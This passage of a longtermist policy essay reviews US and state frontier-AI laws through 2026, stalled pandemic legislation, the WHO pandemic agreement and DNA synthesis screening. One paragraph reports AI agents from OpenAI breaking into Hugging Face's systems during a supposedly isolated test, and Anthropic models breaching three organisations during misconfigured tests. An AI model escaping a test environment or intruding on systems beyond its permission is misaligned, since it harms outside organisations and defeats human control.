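New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows a similar plan. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with higher penalties for repeat violations. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 is another state measure on frontier AI. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed requiring companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia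 withdrew the proposal in 2026 but plans to bring it back, so there is some Republican interest in this kind of law too.

### The federal dispute over state laws

State laws are more durable than an executive order, but Congress can override them through preemption. Technology companies want a single national standard, while many state politicians think the federal government would use one to remove rules without replacing them.

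The first attempt to block state AI laws failed on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. Trump then issued Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened states that had "onerous" ones with the loss of some federal broadband money. The order, published in the Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents (2025), also directed the head of the Federal Communications Commission to begin considering a national reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. Trump had ended a federal reporting duty for AI developers eleven months earlier.

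An executive order can't repeal a state law. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made this objection to each federal move, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules already overrode some state AI laws by implication, and EPIC replied that the commission lacked the authority to say so. But pressure can change a state law without a court ruling. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026, before any court had decided the cases, the state replaced it with a law based on giving notice. EPIC said the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements. Connecticut's governor resisted similar pressure from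 industry and signed a broad AI law that year.

The leading proposal in Congress threatens the state laws that longtermists value most, those in California and New York, whose central requirements are that developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft in June 2026 that would have overridden state laws for three years. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. It would also bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency,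 auditing and incident reporting, but would let them protect children and regulate the people who use AI.

Whether that would be a loss depends on the federal rules that replaced them. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary the power, which Biden's order lacked, to suspend or restrict a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A longtermist might reasonably trade two state disclosure laws for that power. But states could not respond to new dangers while the ban lasted, and Fiefia told the panel that Keith covered, "Three years is a lifetime in AI". He was willing to leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government but wanted states to keep control of matters such as deepfakes and fraud.

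In November Trahan proposed what she called floor preemption, under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. By the end of the month, Obernolte had not agreed to her changes, and she had published only a summary, not the full text. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, said that companies wanted a harmonised national approach. Letting every stricter state law stand would leave them with some of the variation they wanted to avoid.

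### Renewed attention in 2026

The Trump administration returned to testing frontier models in 2026 because of what they could do in cyberattacks. An outline of a new executive order would have asked companies for 90 days' access to their models before public release. Defense One (2026) reports that the White House abandoned that version after industry complained of overregulation, and that the final order cut the period to 30 days.

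Trump signed it as Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to design a voluntary scheme through which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their abilities in cyberattack and defence. NIST, the renamed institute's parent body, has only a consultative role. The order states that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licences or permits for new models.

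The Congressional Research Service found that some of the order's tasks resembled those in Biden's, but described a shift from making AI safe towards protecting computer systems from attack. It warned that the scheme would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, if officials defined the covered models too narrowly or if 30 days proved too short. It also noted that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities. The government could therefore act against a particular model without a general law for doing so, though companies cannot easily plan around powers used case by case.

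The danger then became much easier to see. In July, during what was meant to be an isolated test, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that can carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation in August. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. Members of Congress responded with bills that would make developers liable for hacking by their agents and require companies to be able to shut down their systems.

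On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on advanced AI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The external auditor is an improvement on the promises of July 2023, but nobody can enforce the accord in court, so the White House is relying on voluntary compliance, as it did three years earlier.

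Voters added pressure in November, when they gave Democrats both houses of Congress and passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The poll is a poor guide to concern about extinction, because a voter who objected to a data centre's electricity use would have given the same answer as one who feared losing control of AI.

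The proposals nevertheless ranged well beyond those of 2023. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to pause advanced AI development until Congress established a federal safety agency. Wiener won a seat in the House and wants federal safety standards with independent checks. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

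None of this guarantees legislation. Trump can still veto bills until January 2029, and any bill that doesn't pass before the old Congress ends in January 2027 has to start again. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee chairs are already lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it could take work from their own committees. Tighter limits on sales of advanced chips to China have the best immediate prospects, and House leaders of both parties want to add them to the annual defence bill. Legislators took these limits up again in November because of allegations that a large Nvidia customer had helped supply restricted chips to China.

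### Whether the later measures grew from 2023

Some of the 2026 debate clearly grew out of the earlier window. SB 1047, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act all reused the threshold of 10^26 operations from Biden's order. A shared number is weak evidence by itself, since drafters often copy figures for convenience, but the same senator also wrote both California bills, and SB 53 made companies publish the kind of framework they had promised in Seoul. The veto of SB 1047 led to the expert report and then to SB 53, which the governor signed, and this counts against the view that the failed push only strengthened its opponents.

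The federal measures of 2026 look different, because the president who signed the June order and the September accord had revoked Biden's order and owed nothing politically to its supporters. He acted after models became capable of serious cyberattacks, a threat that any government would have wanted to examine. The hacking bills respond to incidents that nobody in Congress could have described in 2023. Barnett's prediction that governments would respond more strongly as AI became more powerful fits these measures well, although the response has so far been mostly voluntary.

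The comparison between the two suggests that early advocacy gave later legislators tested drafts, a threshold that few companies crossed, testing institutes and some experience of reporting, but not the political will to make companies comply. Where that will emerged, it came from new events. Without the work of 2023, California might have needed another year or two to pass something like SB 53, and Europe's rules for the riskiest models might have been weaker. The June order and the accord would probably still have appeared at about the time they did.

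A delay of a year or two matters much more if powerful AI arrives within a few years than if it takes decades. It is also unclear how much risk the surviving measures removed. They require companies to disclose plans and incidents, and in Europe also to assess and reduce risks, but none of the American laws in force among them lets an official stop the release of a model simply because it is too dangerous.

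| Measure | Binding force | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction-risk statement, May 2023 | None | Still public; created no duty or institution |
| White House company commitments, July 2023 | Voluntary | Unenforceable; state laws now cover some of the same subjects |
| Senate AI Insight Forums, September to December 2023 | None | Ended; no major AI law followed in 2024 |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Compulsory reports from developers and cluster owners above the thresholds | Revoked on 20 January 2025 |
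| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | None | Later summits moved away from safety |
| UK AI Safety Institute, 2023 | Tests models with developers' agreement | Renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025 |
| US AI Safety Institute, 2023 | Tests models with developers' agreement | Renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model rules | Binding, with fines | Duties began in August 2025 and enforcement powers in August 2026 |
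| California SB 1047, 2024 | Would have been binding | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53, 2025 | Binding, with civil penalties | In force since January 2026; exposed to federal preemption |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | Binding, with civil penalties | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; exposed to federal preemption |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Directs federal agencies; cannot repeal state laws | Dispute over state laws continues |
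| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Directs federal agencies; voluntary for developers | In force |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary | Signed by six companies |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Would be binding | Not passed; Trahan is rewriting it |

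## Why pandemic legislation stalled and what the stall showed

Congress had been late with PAHPA before. The spending authorisations in the original 2006 law ran out in September 2011, and Congress took about 17 months to renew them. At the next deadline, in September 2018, it was almost nine months late. A longtermist who saw the law lapse again on 30 September 2023 could reasonably have expected a renewal within a year or two, but more than three years later Congress still hasn't passed one. That could be a reason to think pandemic work achieves little, if the renewal failed for reasons that affect the whole field and the law has much to do with engineered pandemics.

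### What PAHPA authorises

Congress passed PAHPA in 2006, after several emergencies had gone badly. *Never Forget. Always Prepare* (2026), a post by the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, the federal agency for medical emergencies, describes how some federal medical teams had no clear direction about where to go on 11 September 2001 and waited at staging areas while officials worked out how to use them. Hurricane Katrina exposed further weaknesses in 2005. Fear of avian influenza that year also prompted reviews of state and local health departments, which generally found them unprepared to detect and respond quickly to a deadly outbreak, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2024). The law confirmed the Department of Health and Human Services as leader of the federal medical response.

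The act also created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays companies to take vaccines, drugs and tests through the late stages of development and buys some of the results. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Reauthorizing the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (PAHPA)* credits BARDA with helping 95 products win approval or clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). PAHPA also covers the Strategic National Stockpile, which holds smallpox vaccine and general supplies such as masks, and the National Disaster Medical System, which sends medical staff and equipment to states that ask for help. Two grant programmes fund emergency planning, one in hospitals and one in state and local health departments. Other provisions cover disease surveillance and people at particular risk, such as children.

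Both renewals had broad bipartisan support, and each responded to recent outbreaks. The H1N1 influenza pandemic had mainly affected children, so the 2013 version included new provisions on their medical needs. The 2019 version, which followed Ebola and Zika, added several infectious disease programmes. Neither party had much to gain from opposing these additions. The law also had a consistent advocate in Senator Richard Burr, a Republican who sponsored the original act and worked on the renewals. He retired in January 2023, nine months before the next renewal deadline.

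By this pattern, COVID-19 should have led to the most ambitious renewal yet. It had tested every programme in the law, but it had also divided the parties over vaccines, public health agencies and federal powers.

### How the 2023 renewal failed

In July 2023, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee put forward two bills to renew the law. The American Hospital Association reported that both passed the committee on party lines because Democrats objected to the lack of provisions on drug shortages. The Democrats introduced their own bill. With support from both parties, the Senate health committee approved a single bill that included a whole section on drug shortages.

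Hospitals were then running short of common medicines, including some chemotherapy drugs. Democrats wanted to use PAHPA to give the FDA more authority to deal with such shortages. Republicans distrusted the FDA after the pandemic and argued that drug shortages were outside the law's scope. Representative Brett Guthrie, who chaired the House health subcommittee, told Axios in January 2024 that this dispute had kept Democrats from voting for the renewal. He acknowledged that it would be hard to pass anything without them.

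Guthrie needed Democratic votes because the Republican majority was tiny and some of its members opposed the bill for other reasons. Representative Chip Roy had led a group of conservatives in urging the Speaker not to hold a vote on it without lower spending, a commission on vaccine liability and the release of certain COVID-19 data. Roy worried about renewing the programme unchanged because of how the government had promoted and distributed vaccines. Concessions to his group would have made Democratic support harder to win.

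A bill of this kind also needs a "vehicle", a larger bill that Congress has to pass and that leaders can attach smaller ones to. Guthrie thought finding one was the bigger problem. Congress was funding the government through a series of short stopgap bills, House Republicans removed their own Speaker in October 2023, and each new deadline took up the time of the leaders who would have had to settle the dispute.

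Congress nearly renewed PAHPA in December 2024, when leaders of both parties agreed on terms and included the renewal in a large year-end funding bill. President-elect Trump, his running mate JD Vance and Elon Musk then condemned the bill (BioCentury, *Trump, Musk sink spending bill, which aimed to extend pediatric review vouchers*, 2024), and its 116-page replacement left out the renewal (Axios, 2024). Murphy's *The Future of PAHPA and National Public Health Preparedness* (2026) attributes the removal to the Trump team's concerns about the size and scope of the whole package.

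Representative Neal Dunn, a Republican, took over the renewal in 2026 with Lori Trahan, the Democrat who is also rewriting the FRONTIER Act on AI. They introduced their bill on 24 November, which left very little time before the outgoing Congress ends in January (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act*, 2026). Nine Republicans missed every House vote during one week in mid-November, leaving the party without a majority for floor votes, and the House then adjourned until 30 November (Rosenberg, *Republican Hopes Fade for Passing Major Lame-Duck Priorities*, 2026).

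Pandemic legislation could be attached to a larger bill in December. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) reports that current stopgap funding ends on 11 December, and the National Law Review's *Setting Up the Lame Duck* counts nearly 20 health programmes that expire on 31 December. But on the day Dunn and Trahan introduced their bill, the National Journal's *Committee leaders seek new pay-fors for potential health care package* (2026) reported that committee leaders were still looking for ways to pay for a health package.

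### What lapsed and what continued

In American budgeting, an authorisation sets up a programme or recommends how much to spend on it, while a separate appropriation provides the money. Most of the PAHPA provisions that expired in 2023 authorised spending, and Congress kept funding several of the programmes, including the grants to hospitals and health departments. According to Axios' *The expiring programs Congress needs to address* (October 2024), continued funding made renewal less urgent and left improvements on hold.

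Other provisions were legal powers that expired on a fixed date unless Congress extended them. The stopgap bills extended seven of these, including the power to hire staff directly for the National Disaster Medical System, the power of states to reassign federally funded health workers in an emergency, three advisory committees, and some exemptions from competition and disclosure law that help companies work with BARDA. Congress extended them for weeks at a time at first, then to the end of 2024, to March 2025 and to September 2025. ASTHO, the association of state health officials, regretted in its update *December* (2024) that the December extension did not reauthorise the two grant programmes. In February 2026 Murphy still described the authorisation of many PAHPA programmes as "cobbled together through continuing resolutions".

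At least one incentive disappeared in autumn 2023, when a federal voucher scheme expired. Under the scheme, a company that won approval for a drug or vaccine against a recognised biological or chemical threat received a voucher for faster FDA review of another product. The company could use the voucher or sell it, often for around $100 million. Senator Bernie Sanders, who then chaired the Senate health committee, opposed vouchers of this kind.

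Trahan's office argues that the lapse created uncertainty for health agencies, companies and suppliers. This is plausible for countermeasures, since a company that makes an anthrax treatment may have no large customer except the government. But nobody has shown how many products the uncertainty delayed, and how much money Congress provides probably matters more. CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports in *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* that in July 2026 federal agencies put their needs at $53.3 billion over three years, compared with the roughly $20 billion they would receive if funding stayed level. BARDA had $1.8 billion in 2026 and wanted $13.7 billion in 2027. The requests are the agencies' own judgment of what they could use, and Prashant Yadav of the Council on Foreign Relations told CIDRAP that the budget contained no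 cohesive plan of action. Renewing PAHPA would not by itself close the gap, because Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

Meanwhile, the Trump administration has changed the system without Congress. Executive Order 14239, from March 2025, moves more responsibility for disaster planning from the federal government to states and local authorities. Murphy reports that states would have to judge their own readiness, including their supplies of protective equipment and medicines. This change could matter more to a hospital short of masks than the expired authorisation.

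### The larger attempts of 2021 and 2022

The PAHPA renewal was modest compared with what the Biden administration and longtermist groups had sought during the pandemic. In January 2021 the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, which Open Philanthropy had helped fund, called for an "Apollo Program" costing $10 billion a year for ten years. In March President Biden included $30 billion over four years for pandemic preparedness in his jobs and infrastructure plan.

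In September 2021 the White House published a fuller plan that would cost $65.3 billion over seven to ten years, including $24.2 billion for vaccines. The goal was for scientists to be able to design, test and approve a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a threat, and for manufacturers to supply the whole country within 130 days. The plan also included better masks, earlier detection of outbreaks and buildings that did less to spread disease. It was closer to longtermist priorities than most public health spending, because much of it would work against a pathogen nobody had seen before.

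Guarding Against Pandemics, the group led by Gabe Bankman-Fried, campaigned for the $30 billion. By July 2021, reports from the negotiations put the likely amount at about $5 billion. The social spending bill that the House passed in November contained roughly $10 billion for public health, including about $3 billion for pandemic preparedness. The bill died in the Senate when Joe Manchin refused to support it. When Democrats revived parts of the bill as the Inflation Reduction Act in August 2022, they left pandemic preparedness out.

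By then Congress had grown reluctant to spend even on the ongoing pandemic. In March 2022 House leaders removed $15.6 billion of COVID-19 aid from a funding bill after a dispute over how to pay for it. The same month Biden asked for $88.2 billion over five years to prepare for future pandemics, and Congress did not provide it.

This failure is harder for biosecurity advocates to explain than the lapse of PAHPA. COVID-19 had killed more than 650,000 Americans by September 2021, the president supported the spending, his party controlled both houses, and longtermists had professional lobbyists backed by a rich donor. Preparedness still lost out to programmes such as childcare and tax credits, whose beneficiaries would notice them at once. As the bill shrank, spending whose benefits might not appear for decades was relatively easy to cut.

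Congress did pass one pandemic law, the PREVENT Pandemics Act, which it attached to the annual funding bill in December 2022. Burr had written the act with the Democratic senator Patty Murray. The act created a White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy to coordinate federal agencies, and it amended several provisions that legislators would usually have updated in a PAHPA renewal. It left out the independent commission on COVID-19 that Murray and Burr had proposed, and it provided far less money than Biden's plan had called for.

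The PREVENT Pandemics Act may have made the next renewal harder. It dealt with some of the more widely supported changes nine months early, so legislators had less to lose by letting PAHPA wait, although nobody has documented that they reasoned this way. The new White House office opened in July 2023, but by the spring of 2025 press reports described it as having almost no staff, even though the law that created it was still in force. A president can't abolish a statutory office by executive order but can leave it unstaffed.

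Because of the FTX collapse, the failure to renew PAHPA in 2023 also does not show what a large longtermist campaign could achieve. Guarding Against Pandemics, the best-financed longtermist lobby for pandemic spending, lost both its donor and its leader, Gabe Bankman-Fried, in the month that FTX failed, ten months before the PAHPA deadline. The Johns Hopkins Center, another recipient of Open Philanthropy money, did continue to press for renewal.

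### The WHO pandemic agreement

Negotiators at the World Health Organization (WHO) had made more progress by 2025. In December 2021 member states agreed to draft a pandemic agreement and set a deadline of May 2024, which they missed mainly because richer and poorer countries disagreed about sharing pathogens, medicines and technology. They then extended the talks for up to a year. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the US to leave WHO and stop taking part in the negotiations. The remaining countries adopted the agreement on 20 May 2025, after a committee vote of 124 to none with 11 abstentions. WHO describes the agreement as legally binding, but no country is bound by it yet.

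Member states reached agreement by leaving the most difficult subject, pathogen access and benefit-sharing, to an annex. Under the planned system, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20 percent of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO during a pandemic, with at least half of that donated. The World Health Assembly expected to consider the annex in May 2026. *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, a WHO release republished by Africa Global Village, reports that the negotiators instead asked for up to another year and confirmed that countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is finished.

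African countries, among others, fear that they will hand over pathogens and then wait in line for the vaccines, as they did during COVID-19. Their proposed "federated model" would keep samples and data under the control of countries or regions. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) explains that before using these samples and data, a manufacturer would have to accept an access agreement and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO. According to the Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, developed countries want users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences. But if nobody knows who has used a sequence, WHO can't easily make the user share the resulting vaccine.

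A serious argument for anonymous access is that a registration system could slow scientists down. They began designing COVID-19 vaccines within days of the first genetic sequence's publication in January 2020. Some negotiators add that companies will obtain sequences whatever the agreement contains. Pakistan, speaking for countries in the eastern Mediterranean region, replied in November 2026 that countries would share faster if they could see what they received in return.

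Progress has been slow. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for the advocacy group Third World Network, reports that delegates at a September meeting were still discussing which laboratories and databases would take part and what counted as a pathogen with pandemic potential. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), from 13 November, gives May 2027 as the new target. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement for it to take effect, which is unlikely to happen before 2028.

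The agreement would only partly address the risk of engineered pandemics. Its draft definition of a pathogen with pandemic potential covers anything that could spread steadily among people and cause a pandemic emergency, so an engineered virus would qualify. Faster sharing would help scientists respond to one. The agreement also calls for countries to manage the risk of accidents and misuse in laboratories, but it doesn't provide for inspections and would do little to stop a determined group from making a pathogen.

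### Stalled bills and tractability

The reasons for a bill's failure are better evidence about tractability than the failure itself. The disputes were over drug shortages and the size of the December 2024 package, not over whether the country should prepare for pandemics, so another pandemic expert could have done little to resolve them. More than 100 organisations were already urging Congress to renew the law, according to the Johns Hopkins Center, so this campaign was not badly neglected. An extra dollar for general lobbying on PAHPA in 2023 probably had a low return, though someone able to broker a compromise on drug shortages might have been very useful.

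That conclusion doesn't apply to all pandemic legislation. A single defeat is weak evidence that the attempt was a mistake, because a campaign can be worth funding even if it will probably fail. If the 2021 lobbying had raised the chance of getting the $30 billion by just one percentage point, it would have added $300 million in expected public spending, many times its cost. That figure overstates the benefit to a longtermist, who would care more about some parts of the spending than others, and nobody knows whether the lobbying raised the chance at all.

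PAHPA is also a poor stand-in for the policies longtermists most wanted. Its hospital grants, medical teams and advisory committees are designed for hurricanes, chemical accidents and ordinary outbreaks as well as attacks. They would help in any pandemic, but a pathogen designed to spread widely and kill a large share of those infected could overwhelm them. BARDA's products mostly treat or prevent known threats such as anthrax and smallpox, so they might be useless against a new virus. Its experience of developing vaccines quickly would be more valuable. Trahan introduced the Disease X Act in 2023 to direct BARDA towards pathogens scientists have not yet identified. The stockpiled masks and the surveillance programmes would also help against an unfamiliar disease, if there were enough masks and the tests could detect it.

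PAHPA mainly concerns response, so even a generous renewal would have left much of prevention to other measures, such as rules on DNA synthesis. A longtermist could have regretted the lapse without thinking it a large setback for preventing extinction.

The contrast with AI in 2023 also looks smaller when similar measures are compared. Biden's AI order needed only his signature, while renewing PAHPA needed majorities in a divided Congress. That Congress didn't pass a comprehensive AI law in 2023 either.

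| Kind of action | AI | Pandemics |
|---|---|---|
| Act of Congress, 2022 and 2023 | No comprehensive law | PREVENT Pandemics Act passed in December 2022; PAHPA renewal failed in 2023 |
| Action by the White House in 2023 | Executive Order 14110, revoked in January 2025 | New pandemic office opened in July; almost without staff by spring 2025 |
| International agreement | Bletchley Declaration, five months after Sunak announced the summit; no binding duties | WHO agreement, after three and a half years; binding on countries that ratify it, but not yet open for signature |

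Judged by acts of Congress alone, biosecurity did slightly better than AI over those two years. Berger's examples of progress on AI came mainly from presidents, ministers and summits. They can act faster than legislatures, but their decisions are easier to undo.

His defenders can reasonably reply that officials were writing new AI policies in 2023 and needed people to help draft them, whereas the text of PAHPA was largely written and waiting for a vote. An adviser choosing between the two might well have had more influence on the AI order. This was a reason for experienced policy advisers to work on AI that year, but it matters much less for an engineer or project manager, whose biosecurity work might not involve Congress.

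### Work that needs no new law

Much of the straightforward biosecurity work that Cotra later recommended to generalists consists of making, testing and distributing physical defences. Masks, disease monitoring and cleaner indoor air can reduce a pathogen's spread before there is a vaccine. Donors can start such projects without waiting for Congress, though some projects would eventually need government money or approval.

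Reusable masks are the simplest case. Hospitals ran short of disposable N95 masks in 2020, partly because those handed out from the national stockpile during the 2009 influenza pandemic had never been fully replaced. Allegheny Health Network, a Pittsburgh hospital group, gave staff reusable rubber masks with replaceable filters. Sricharan Chalikonda and colleagues reported in 2020 that this cut the need for disposable N95s by about 95 percent, at roughly a tenth of the monthly cost. A worker with a reusable mask does not need daily deliveries, which matters if a pandemic stops factories and lorries.

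The Allegheny result measures supply and cost, not how many infections the masks prevented. The masks also have to fit, staff have to clean them, and some models muffle speech. At an assumed $30 each, masks for 10 million essential workers would cost $300 million, about twice what Coefficient Giving had committed to all its biosecurity work in 2026 as of September. A foundation could pay for a large reserve or prove that a cheaper design works, but protecting a whole workforce would probably need a public buyer. Under the 2025 order, that buyer may have to be a state.

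Monitoring sewage for pathogens can give earlier warning than waiting for patients to seek tests. In a study published in *Nature* in 2022, Smruthi Karthikeyan and colleagues sequenced virus samples from wastewater in San Diego and found new variants of the COVID-19 virus up to 14 days before clinical testing did. They also found cases of spread that clinical sequencing had missed. An outbreak that doubles every four days grows more than elevenfold in two weeks.

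But the San Diego team knew which virus to look for. To find an unknown engineered pathogen, a laboratory would have to sequence all the genetic material in a sample and pick out something suspicious from an enormous number of harmless bacteria and viruses. This is more expensive and may not detect a rare pathogen until many people are infected. A pathogen that reached sewage only in small amounts would be even harder to find. Early warning is also of little use unless officials are prepared to act on an uncertain signal, which is partly a political problem.

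Germicidal light could reduce airborne infection without requiring people to change their behaviour. Ultraviolet light at a wavelength of about 222 nanometres, known as far-UVC, damages microbes but penetrates human skin and eyes much less deeply than conventional germicidal light. In 2022, Ewan Eadie and colleagues tested it in a room-sized chamber into which they continuously released *Staphylococcus aureus* bacteria. Five lamps reduced the level of bacteria in the air by 98.4 percent. Matching that with ventilation would have meant replacing the air another 184 times an hour. American guidance for ordinary buildings recommends replacing it about five times an hour.

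A chamber full of airborne bacteria is very different from a school or an office, where people infect one another at close range and move between rooms with and without lamps. A trial of a different kind of germicidal light in four Australian care homes, published in 2025, found no statistically clear reduction in respiratory infections in its main comparison, though a secondary analysis was more favourable. Far-UVC lamps can also create ozone, which irritates the lungs, and researchers have less evidence on years of daily exposure than on short-term safety. Donors can fund the missing trials without new laws. Even if the trials go well, most building owners will want a recognised safety standard before they install the lamps, and few will pay for protection against a pandemic that may never come unless the lamps also reduce ordinary colds and flu.

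## What biosecurity gained and lost through AI policy

Executive Order 14110, the AI order of October 2023, contained a rule that biosecurity advocates had failed to get from Congress. In July of that year, Senator Edward Markey and Representative Anna Eshoo introduced a bill to make American suppliers of synthetic DNA check their customers' orders for dangerous uses, but Congress did not pass it. The executive order required federal agencies to make such checks a condition of their research grants. This suggests that AI and biosecurity did not simply compete for the government's attention.

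### The biological provisions of Executive Order 14110

Developers had to report a model trained mainly on biological sequences if training it took more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the threshold for other models. These models learn from genetic or protein sequences as chatbots learn from text, and researchers use them to design drugs and enzymes. They are far smaller than the leading chatbots, so they would have fallen below the general threshold. ESM3, a protein model EvolutionaryScale announced in June 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train, ten times the biological threshold and a hundredth of the general one.

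The lower threshold had little time to have any effect. The quarterly reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 included only the general threshold, and Trump revoked the order four months later. The lower threshold was also a crude test, because a biological model's danger depends heavily on which sequences it was trained on. Most of the developers it covered would also have been working on medicine.

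The order also required the Department of Homeland Security to assess how AI might help someone make biological and other weapons of mass destruction. It required the Defense Department to pay for a study of AI and biosecurity by the National Academies, which advise the government on science. The Academies published the study in March 2025, after the order had been revoked.

The DNA provision lasted longest. It gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) 180 days to write a screening framework. Agencies that fund the life sciences then had to require their grantees to buy only from suppliers that followed it.

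### How screening works

A customer orders synthetic DNA by sending the supplier a sequence as a text file. Before making the DNA, the supplier compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack writes that when a sequence matches, staff at his company and others like it look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. Suppliers also keep records so that investigators can later trace who ordered what.

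The policy appeals to people worried about AI because it works no matter where a dangerous design comes from. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains that a design on a computer still has to be physically made, and that DNA suppliers are among the few places where someone can stop that from happening.

Many large suppliers have screened voluntarily since they formed an industry consortium in 2009. But screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away, so a competitor that skips it may win the sale. Gammack calls the arrangement "largely an honor system" and wants the government to regulate his industry. A rule for every company would take away the advantage of those that do not screen.

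### From the 2024 framework to the 2026 policy

Federal officials first published voluntary screening guidance in 2010 and finished revising it in 2023. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) reports that the AI order then turned that guidance into a funding requirement. The White House announced the requirement on 29 April 2024 in OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which presented DNA screening as a way to "manage the risks of AI".

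According to *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suppliers had to declare that they screened customers and sequences, report suspicious orders to the FBI, keep records and meet basic information security standards. The framework also covered benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a customer's laboratory. From October 2026 suppliers would have had to screen for a wider range of sequences, including some that contribute to disease but do not come from an organism on a government list, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explains in its guide to the framework.

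Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025, but this did not cancel the framework, which was a separate document. The rule for grantees was due to take effect in late April. On 5 May Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which mainly concerned gain-of-function research (experiments that could make a biological agent more dangerous). It also gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the screening framework and add a way to enforce it.

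The May order also asked for legislative proposals, because a funding condition doesn't apply to laboratories that take no federal money. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI policy group, welcomed this in its *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) and urged OSTP to approach Congress sooner. A group on the AI side of the supposed rivalry was therefore lobbying for biosecurity.

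In July 2025, six months after President Trump revoked the first order, his White House published an AI Action Plan that brought DNA screening back into AI policy. The plan again called for institutions with federal research funding to use DNA suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. It also called for enforcement instead of reliance on suppliers' own declarations, and for a way for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers.

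OSTP then missed its August deadline by 15 months, and suppliers could not be sure which rules applied. ChinaTalk wrote in September 2026 that the administration had scrapped the old framework and had "largely" stopped paying attention to biosecurity. But on 2 October, Ram (2026) warned in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the framework's wider definition of a dangerous sequence would take effect in 11 days and that officials had not issued the promised guidance.

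Pressure for a rule had meanwhile grown. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined biologists, security experts and former White House officials in an open letter asking Congress to require screening and record-keeping. According to ChinaTalk, that summer's AI incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face, persuaded people in Washington that the dangers of frontier AI, biological ones included, might be real. On 5 November the White House issued its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening.

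### What binds suppliers now

The new policy binds researchers directly and suppliers only indirectly. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from a certified "Adherent Supplier". NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, sets out what a supplier has to do to qualify:

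- screen every order above a minimum length with a system that NIST has verified
- check who its customers are
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years.

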